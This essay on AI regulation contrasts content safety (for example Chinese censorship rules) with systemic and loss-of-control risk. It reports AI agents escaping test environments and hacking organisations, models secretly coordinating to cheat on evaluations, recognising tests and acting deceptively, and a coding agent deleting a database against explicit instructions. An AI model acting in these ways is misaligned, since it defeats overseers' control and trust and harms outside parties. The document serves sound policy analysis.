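# Content Safety and Systemic Risk in AI Regulation: China, the European Union, the United States and Other Countries

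## Two ideas of what AI safety rules are for

AI safety rules are the laws, standards and official guidelines that governments use to try to stop artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Governments disagree about which harms to prevent. Some rules restrict what a system says or shows, such as a chatbot inciting terrorism or an image generator digitally undressing a real person. Other rules concern what a powerful model is able to do, such as help someone build a weapon or escape from the computers on which its developer is testing it. Both kinds are called "AI safety regulation", so a country described as having it can have strict rules of one kind and almost none of the other.

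"Content safety" is the aim of keeping an AI system's outputs free of illegal, harmful or politically forbidden material. Engineers often use the phrase more narrowly. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA lists it with bias and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) as one of several unwanted behaviours. "Systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The term causes confusion because it is also used in other ways. The European Union's AI Act gives it a narrower legal definition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, uses it for the effects of AI on jobs and on people's autonomy.

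### Four cases

A chatbot on the Chinese market is politically banned from saying that Taiwan moved to democracy. In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, tried questions of this sort using a sample test set that its makers had marketed as a supplement to a Chinese safety standard. A model from the company Zhipu AI gave the answer that was safe by the test set's logic: "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan".

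Three more cases are an image generator that produces a sexual deepfake (a fabricated picture of a real person), a chatbot that gives a user workable instructions for making a pathogen, and an agent that leaves the closed environment in which its developer is testing it. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human intervention. ABC News reported on such an escape in July 2026, in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

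| Case | Where is the harm? | When can anyone detect it? | Who can prevent it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically banned answer | In the text | On reading it | The service provider | Largely |
| Sexual deepfake | In the picture | On seeing it and knowing there was no consent | The provider; platforms that host the picture | In part |
| Pathogen instructions | In the text and in the model's ability to write it | On reading it, or earlier by testing the model | The developer and provider; DNA suppliers | No, once someone has the knowledge |
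| Agent leaves its test | In what the model can do, and does | Sometimes only afterwards, from records | The developer | It depends how far the agent got |

The harm from a banned answer or a deepfake comes from the output itself. A Chinese censor would have no objection to a model that could describe Taiwan's elections but never did so for a Chinese user. An AI agent that escapes confinement may produce no forbidden output. It writes code and sends commands, all of which a filter for pornography or subversion would let through. The danger comes from the system's ability to find security holes and its use of them.

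Different risks are detected in different ways. A moderator can identify a banned answer by reading it, but judging a deepfake also requires knowing whether the person shown agreed to it, which the picture alone does not show. A dangerous capability may not appear in any ordinary conversation, so developers use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm regardless of what it normally says. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise that a prompt is a test, and it is unclear whether biological and chemical evaluations overstate or understate the danger. Developers can also be slow to notice misconduct in their own tests. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had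 stopped answering cybersecurity test questions and had set up a secret message board to swap ways to cheat.

Who can step in depends on the risk. Content rules rely on the company that runs the service and, behind it, on the platforms where outputs circulate. But open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so when somebody makes deepfakes with one at home, there is no provider for a regulator to fine. With pathogens, more parties can help. A developer can leave pathogen data out of training, train the model to refuse, or restrict access to it, and the companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many of the safeguards inside models have not been thoroughly tested, and users can strip them from open-weight models. Preventing an agent's escape depends almost entirely on the developer.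 The escape can also happen before any product exists, so a rule that takes effect when a service opens to the public can come too late.

Only some content harms are easy to reverse, though reversibility is where people are most tempted to treat them all as minor. The provider can delete the banned answer and adjust the filter. Platforms can take down copies of the deepfake, but they may never find all of them, and the injury to the person remains. Still, the damage from one picture is limited, and a provider can stop the next one. Nobody can recall knowledge of how to make a pathogen, or the parameters of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A developer can shut down an agent that is still running on machines the developer controls, but that does not undo any data theft.

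The pathogen case belongs to both kinds. The instructions are text, so blocking them is useful content moderation, but the ability remains in the model. A content regulator could reasonably pass a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens on the official test. A regulator worried about systemic risk would want to know what the same model does after someone removes the refusals, and how much its help adds to what a search engine provides. Controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but this is not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for larger studies, and experts still disagree about whether the help mainly goes to novices or speeds up people who already have the skills.

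### Loss of control, and how it differs from misuse

The agent that leaves its test raises the risk that specialists call loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and regaining control is hard or impossible. That last condition narrows the term considerably, and not everyone includes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" and distinguishes these from today's malfunctions. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, refers only to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

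Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, show what hangs on the difference. They cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Nobody had reliably directed it, so the Code's wording arguably covers the event. Regaining control was easy, so the stricter definition does not. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes wider still and takes in any system that works "beyond the scope intended" by its operators. (Other industries are no help here. In car safety the same phrase can mean a skid.)

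Stix and her co-authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They propose three grades in place of one definition:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example.

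The grades depend on two scales: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. To place scenarios on these scales, Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance.

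The vocabulary is useful, but it is based on limited data. The team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two scales amount to one. The 12 scenarios range in cost from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none is a deviation, the lowest grade and the one where any present-day incident would most likely fall. The boundary for that grade comes from American disaster planning, not from the scenarios. The team says that none of its boundaries are exact. On this scale, an incident in which an agent breaks into three organisations and stops when its developer intervenes would count as a deviation unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. Apollo Research (2025) advises lawmakers to distinguish between the grades, because a country that treats them alike in law may overreact to small failures and be unprepared for large ones.

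Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, simply because AI disrupts something they depend on, and systems far short of superintelligence could do this. The definition looks too broad to use as a legal test. It does, however, separate losing control of a machine from losing control of the things people care about. Writers on the subject often assume that one leads to the other without explaining how.

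Deliberate misuse differs from all three grades because a person wants the harm and the system does what that person asks. The pathogen instructions are an example. In loss of control, the system does something that nobody responsible for it wanted, and the people in charge cannot stop it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an operator who can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the outcome, and it counts malicious use as a separate risk. A criminal who orders an agent to break into a hospital's network is misusing it, even if an escaped agent would have typed the same commands unprompted.

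The two problems call for different remedies. Checking who the customers are helps against misuse, but not against a model that gets out of its own developer's test. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026) that agents built on both companies' models also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, in which only the evaluators gave instructions. Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe grades are. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

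### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so an English translator has to choose between them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The Chinese drafters had supplied their own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET changed "security" to "safety", reasoning that the draft mostly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. But the translation is inconsistent. A chapter called "Training Data Security Requirements" opens with a part called "Data Source Safety".

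English speakers divide safety from security in more than one way, so choosing the right English word would not solve the problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) sets out the usual division, which puts unintended failures under safety and deliberate attacks under security. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai, puts human control over AI under safety, and content and cybersecurity under security. CSET, however, puts a content standard under safety. Neither division matches the one between content safety and systemic risk, so a reader who finds "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document has to check the list of harms to see which is meant.

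The ambiguity has already led to a dispute over a pledge on AI *anquan* ("safety and security" in the English version), which 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. Colville, at the China Media Project, replied that the pledge should be read in light of the fact that ten of the signatories had contributed to a standard that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. This is a fair warning about the word, but it does not show that the companies ignore catastrophic risk, since a firm can censor its chatbot and also worry about weapons. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, describes a meeting in Munich in February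 2025 where Chinese and American experts tried to deal with the vocabulary directly. The two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each wrote its own definitions of nine.

### Where the two aims came from

Content safety grew out of internet regulation. The law faculty of the University of Hong Kong, introducing a panel at its *Regulating Generative Artificial Intelligence Conference*, said that China had spent a decade building a comprehensive system for monitoring online information, with duties for everyone from platforms to users. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the authorities were already used to controlling online content and had a system for doing so. Qiheng Chen, in the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains that they were motivated by the threat that a technology able to generate and spread information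 poses to the Communist Party's control over information.

Several other scholars place content at the centre of China's AI rules. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls control of politically sensitive content the "core driver" of the binding regulations so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing measures mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophe prevention. This finding carries some weight because most of the team work at Chinese universities and are arguing for Chinese regulators to do more. None of these writers thinks content is the only concern. CSET's draft standard also covers copyright, personal data and the supply of chips, and Sheehan and Singer see growing attention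 to weapons and loss of control in China's non-binding guidance.

Concern about systemic risk has a different origin. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, worried about machines escaping human control long before governments began censoring the internet. Governments took up the subject together in November 2023, when Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

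*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants' joint statement published by the UK government, says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, in highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and in some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. It names "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" as sources of danger and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", mainly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It mostly separates these risks from deceptive content, which it mentions in an earlier paragraph near privacy and fairness, though it also includes disinformation among the risks that frontier systems may amplify.

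Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the declaration, including China, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and India. It imposed no duties on them. It also allowed each country to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could endorse the statements about catastrophic harm while its own rules dealt with content.

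## Arguments for and against a separate category for frontier models

The governments that joined the Bletchley Declaration agreed that frontier models carry particular risks, but did not agree that the law should treat those models separately. A separate category would give frontier developers duties that other AI companies do not have, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting accidents or getting permission before a release. Opponents mostly accept that AI needs rules, but they want the rules to apply where people use AI, such as in hospitals, cars or banks. They also want governments to do more to make society difficult to damage. Much of their case comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists.

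### Dangerous abilities come before outputs

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made an early case for treating frontier models as a separate category, four months before the Bletchley Park summit. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes "could" so that duties would begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

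Supporters of a separate category argue that a general-purpose model can pick up an ability nobody planned. Its developer may not notice, since no one can test a model on every possible task. The ability exists as soon as training ends, and from then on a thief can steal the model, or the developer can publish it, before any regulator has seen a harmful output. Rules for a sector such as policing or power supply apply only when someone in that sector uses the model, so they don't cover criminals who use it elsewhere. Supporters conclude that some rules have to apply to the developer, starting during development.

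The worry about models spreading had a recent example. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. The premise about unplanned abilities is more contested. Anderljung and colleagues point to skills that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, such as modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, but they acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether the jumps are real. The argument does not depend on sudden jumps, though, because even a predicted ability exists before the model produces its first output.

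A bigger weakness of the 2023 argument was that its proponents did not think the models then in use had such dangerous abilities yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks this has changed. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* points to his company's model Claude Mythos Preview, whose cybersecurity skills he describes as a risk to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Amodei has a commercial interest in people finding his models powerful, but he is also asking for rules that would bind his company.

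The 2023 definition leaves out narrow systems, however dangerous they are. It would exclude a drug-discovery program that identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. The definition depends as much on whether a model's dangers are unexpected as on how serious they are. Anderljung and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that someone who builds a narrow dangerous tool usually intends the harm or ought to foresee it, so existing law can deal with that person more easily.

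### Harm inside the company

Companies can use their best models internally before selling them. Apollo Research, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), expects that this will generally happen with the most advanced future systems, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why it matters. A research agent inside the company might read private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, whereas a public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Outsiders see none of this, because no customers can complain and no journalists can try the system.

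Rules on public services take effect only when a service reaches the public, and China's rules exempt non-public use entirely. If serious harm can start before then, the law needs a category that covers developers before they have a product. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must file their trial plans before testing.

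The best reply to Kwon and Casper comes from their own legal findings. They reviewed four frontier laws and bills from the European Union and the United States and found gaps in all of them. It is often unclear whether internal use counts. Compliance checks happen at fixed moments, while internal systems change all the time, and regulators have no independent way of learning which systems exist. Kwon and Casper blame habits inherited from product law, in which duties begin when something goes on sale. A frontier category does not fix this if lawmakers bring the same habits to it. Whether a law covers internal use can depend on one phrase. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), for example, discusses a reading on which the EU's duties for general-purpose models begin only once a developer has placed the model "on the market".

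Kwon and Casper's evidence about what happens inside companies is weaker than their legal analysis. Much of it consists of executives' public remarks and claims about what an internal system "might" be able to do. Since they wrote in January 2026, however, agents have broken out of their developers' tests and into other organisations' computers. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that a model can cause harm before it is released.

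### Few developers, low cost

According to Anderljung and colleagues, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, so few companies could make them. A rule aimed at those companies does not affect the thousands of firms that only build on their models. A frontier category therefore imposes little burden, and is worth having even for a government that is unsure how large the danger is. Amodei similarly proposes requiring tests only for models above a certain level of training compute.

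This argument covers only the costs to developers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, consider the people who would lose access to useful tools when a government holds a model back. They also doubt that the group of developers will stay small. By their estimate, publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. A category defined by capability will take in more and more companies, while one defined by the size of the training run will miss cheaper models with the same abilities.

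The burden also depends on how broadly a government defines the category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold and includes agents, groups of agents working together and robots built on frontier models. A law with that scope could cover a great many companies. The burden is low if a handful of firms have to test and report, but not if the law creates a licensing system or bans open-weight models.

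### Harm that nobody can undo

Ordinary product law can tolerate some accidents because the manufacturer can recall the product and compensate the victims. Neither remedy works for a widely copied model or a pandemic. If some frontier harms are like this, a government has to check models before release instead of correcting the rules after the harm occurs. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the software company has had time to fix it.

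Amodei prefers to compare frontier models with aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test them for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

One objection is that checks before release may not find the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agrees with earlier scholars that regulators struggle to identify AI's risks in advance. The 2023 paper gives this some unintended support by quoting Amodei as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

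Another objection is that restricting access to powerful models is the wrong response even if the danger is real. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, accepts that misuse of AI might one day kill thousands or millions of people, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she writes that a strict regime to keep powerful models in few hands would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". She prefers resilience, meaning the ability of a society to absorb an attack or accident and recover. In biosecurity that could mean screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), from the American research institute RAND, argues for resilience on economic grounds, because a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the cost of accidents and misuse.

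These objections are much stronger against bans than against tests. Kapoor and Narayanan object to what they call extraordinary intervention, which acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the harder it is to justify. They place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

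The critics' deeper worry is that the demands will keep growing, and events have gone roughly as they predicted. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws, and by June 2026 Amodei wanted a power to block releases. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His November principles for legislation, as listed by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, included evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei would reply that the danger grew just as quickly, and the sequence of proposals fits either explanation.

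### Safety depends on use: AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known objection is in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. It argues that whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it, which is information the model does not have. For example, a phishing email lures its reader to a fraudulent web page, but the fraud is on the page, which the attacker does not need to show the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The essay concludes that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attacks arrive, in tools such as mail filters and web browsers.

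They admit exceptions. Images of child sexual abuse are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. At first they put sexual deepfakes of adults in the same group, but they changed the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. The correction shows that their argument against frontier rules is also an argument against content rules, because a filter without the context will allow some harmful requests and block some innocent ones.

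Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards work best on the model and others on the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. This is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor never said that work on models was useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further, saying that whether a system can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. That is implausible for phishing but less so for weapons, because a developer can restrict who gets to use a model at all.

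The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse and says little about an agent that leaves its test environment without any criminal involved. *AI as Normal Technology* addresses that case. It compares AI to electricity, which was enormously important but slow to change the world because companies and public bodies took years to reorganise around it. It argues that people will keep control in the meantime because badly controlled AI is bad for business, and that rules for each sector can fill the gap where the market fails. Its main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads the field, while its rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. It concedes that social media went the other way, partly because it is so hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

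Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' or users' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further evidence could show whether the danger is real. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true figure was either zero or 100%, and further measurement could show which. The risk of nuclear war is different because no measurement will bring it to zero. They also think that an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at unimportant ones, so a system with bad judgment would fail early and its makers would redesign it.

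The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, rejects the assumption about speed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, until the models can do what Narayanan and Kapoor think they cannot. The case for sector rules is much stronger if this forecast is wrong. If it is right, much of the normal-technology argument fails, including the claim that institutions will have years to adapt.

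The escapes of 2026 partly support both sides. The agents failed early, in testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a flawed system. But these failures harmed outsiders, which Narayanan and Kapoor's account of a gradual move from unimportant to important tasks does not allow for.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a disaster from which humanity could not recover. In the more familiar "decisive" type, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals quickly overwhelms humanity. In the "accumulative" type, many smaller AI harms weaken economies, governments and public trust over years, until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. No single model causes this collapse, so a regulator who monitors only the most capable models would miss a danger as grave as the one the frontier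 category is meant to prevent.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe anything they read turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

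This is a thought experiment, and it depends more on events that look decisive than its moral suggests. The story ends with a huge cyberattack and has bioterrorism in the background, and frontier rules are meant to prevent both. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that her account still relies heavily on attackers. They worry about inequality, surveillance and lost trust for their own sake, but think these harms are unlikely to end civilisation.

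Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but not that the damage becomes permanent, which is the claim her argument most depends on. She also does not say how anyone would recognise the point of no return. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the build-up of risk across the AI ecosystem as a problem without an agreed method.

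Her paper supports central oversight of advanced AI, along with a network of sector regulators who share data about how harms combine. She criticizes the habit of treating social and existential harms as separate subjects, but she does not see the paper as a case against frontier rules. A frontier category is compatible with her argument as long as someone is also responsible for the connections between these harms.

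### Present harms and powerful companies

Another objection is that frontier rules take attention from people whom AI is already hurting. On this view, governments have limited time, companies prefer to talk about hypothetical disasters, and time spent on those disasters is not spent on discrimination or deepfakes. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a research programme on algorithms and society, made a version of this argument about the Bletchley summit, calling the frontier agenda a wrong turn that looked like "safety washing". Its main evidence was the prominent place given to Elon Musk, whom it accused of ignoring his own safety engineers.

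Anderljung and colleagues had already written that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, with frontier rules as one part of a larger programme. The argument that frontier rules divert attention from present harms needs evidence that one kind of rule crowds out the other, and its supporters offer little. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the US federal government has not enacted even the measures that both camps support, such as transparency and legal protection for safety research. Inertia would explain this just as well as misdirected attention. Their own argument that AI is a normal technology does not excuse neglect of present harms. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which lawyers recommend one another's work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

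The objection that a separate category favors powerful companies has better support. Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers that newcomers cannot. If the leading companies also help write the rules, they can use safety requirements to keep competitors out. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for slower AI development while his company was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration is also a safety risk. When many products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as shared flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s.

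Amodei mentions the charge of regulatory capture but treats it as something people say whenever Anthropic asks for regulation, which is a weak answer. Karpf's own position offers a better one. He agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and wants the government to provide the restraint. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison between outside monitors at Anthropic and bank supervisors, on the grounds that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. His complaint is about who writes the rules and what happens to companies that break them, so someone who shares it could still want a frontier category that is tougher than Amodei's.

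### Is the evidence too thin?

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the more principled objection that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It counts estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe among these beliefs. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI, and experts' guesses often differ by factors of ten or more. The paper concludes that governments should not use such estimates to justify licences or bans.

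People who want frontier rules concede that the risks are poorly understood. Carlucci, Fillingham and Walpole, working with a colleague at the risk-management group SaferAI, tried to find a way to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system. They gave up because there is no agreed way to break the event into steps and no past catastrophe to count. Amodei says that Anthropic held back from proposing strict rules in 2023 and 2024 because no one knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. His company chose to start with transparency so that evidence could build up.

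He now says that the risks "are clearly here". His evidence is much better for cyberattack than for his other three risks, because it rests on capabilities a model has demonstrated. He writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. Even on cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders gained the most from them even though anyone could download them. They still expect difficulties this time, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as badly defended. They published in May 2026, before the July disclosures about escaped agents.

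Thin evidence of risk is a good reason not to ban models based on a forecaster's probability estimate, but it does not justify failing to collect more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the thin-evidence argument, still support transparency requirements for developers of "high-stakes AI systems", accident reporting and whistleblower protection. A government that followed their advice would have to decide which developers to cover, so it would still need some kind of category, with light duties attached.

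### Agents and the line between output and action

The distinction between content safety and systemic risk assumes that what a system says differs from what it can do. But an agent's output may be a command that takes effect. What the agent can do also depends on its tools and permissions, so a mediocre model with a bank's passwords could do more damage than a far more capable model without them. On this view, a category defined by the model uses the wrong criterion.

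In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues identified part of the problem, which is that better tools make the whole system more capable even if the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* offers one solution, a wider category whose boundary shifts with the system's tools, permissions and surroundings. This follows the risk more closely, but a company may find it hard to know from month to month whether the law applies to it.

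*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) proposes dividing authority by type of decision. The company that makes a model has the best claim to decide whether to release it and who gets access to its most dangerous abilities, because only that company can spot some warning signs in time. The business that uses the model has the best claim to decide on particular actions, such as whether an agent may approve a payment. A frontier category could govern the first type of decision, and ordinary sector law the second. This division works least well for internal use, where the same company makes and uses the model, so there is no second company to check its decisions.

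### Joining model tests to hazard analysis

Safety engineers have a way of working that avoids the choice between regulating the model and regulating its use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how traditional engineers assess a machine where it will operate, for example a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. They call this downstream safety. Work on frontier AI is mostly upstream, and looks at what a model might do anywhere. (Upstream, as they use it, includes both evading human control and explaining how to make a bomb, so their division does not match the one between systemic risk and content safety.)

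The engineers argue that accidents in complex systems often happen even when no part has broken. An AI agent working in a company is part of such a system, along with the staff who instruct it, the software that checks its code and the managers who set its permissions. Because testing the model examines only one part of the system, they conclude that developers should also analyse the hazards of everything around it.

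In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) present a theory that treats safety as a matter of control. People give a system commands and receive information about the results, and danger arises when this loop no longer keeps the system within safe limits. The theory covers both a sudden escape and a slow decline in supervision. They do not claim that it solves misalignment or would work for a superintelligent system.

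*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three systems-thinking methods to a coding agent inside a hypothetical frontier company. It bases the company on what Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published, and gives it a reasonable set of safeguards, including logging, human review of code and restricted execution.

- **STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) looks for holes in a plan. The team found about 50 points where the published safety arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. Nobody was named as responsible for pausing or restricting a system, for example, or for reporting incidents. One named authority could expand a deployment, but none could shrink it.
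- **STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) asks how a command could make things worse by being wrong, missing or late. In one scenario the safety team correctly decides to shut down an agent, but internal procedure takes so long that the agent has already done the damage.
- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) asks how ordinary variation can add up to trouble. A company might grant a few more exceptions, drop alerts that never found anything and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agent writes ever more code. Each decision is sensible, and together they loosen every safeguard at once.

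FRAM also identified a subtler hazard. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the two match, and may not ask whether the code is a good idea. Giving reviewers more time would not help, since even a careful reviewer will have read the explanation first. And as the agent writes more of the codebase, people and programs come to judge its later work against its own habits.

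Tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of this. However, the study does not show that any of it happens, because the company is invented and the documents behind it describe how work is supposed to go. The authors say that other analysts would probably have identified different hazards, and they used language models to suggest some of the candidates. They also rejected two patterns that did not hold up, which is a good sign. The most serious limit is that FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent deliberately trying to evade its monitors would break that assumption, and many supporters of frontier rules worry mainly about such an agent, so tests of what a model can and will do remain necessary.

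Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to ask for regular figures on how the safeguards are working, such as how long it takes to act on an alert and how much agent-written code each reviewer handles. The public would see summaries, and a designated auditor would see the details in confidence. This would still be a rule for frontier developers, but it would regulate a company's working practices as well as its model, so it addresses much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context. It would do little about someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

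### Which disputes are about facts

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could in principle establish. They can measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and track whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI that finds software flaws, although the answer may change with each generation of models. The forecast that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years can be tested only by waiting, which would defeat the purpose of rules meant to take effect before that happens.

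Other questions are about values. One is how much a state may restrict a company that has harmed no one in order to stop a stranger from misusing its product. Another is how it should weigh a small chance of extinction, with the loss of all future lives, against certain but smaller benefits today. Two people could agree on every probability and still answer these questions differently. The complaint that the evidence is thin is also partly about values, because the amount of evidence needed to justify a restriction depends on whether one is more afraid of acting too early or too late.

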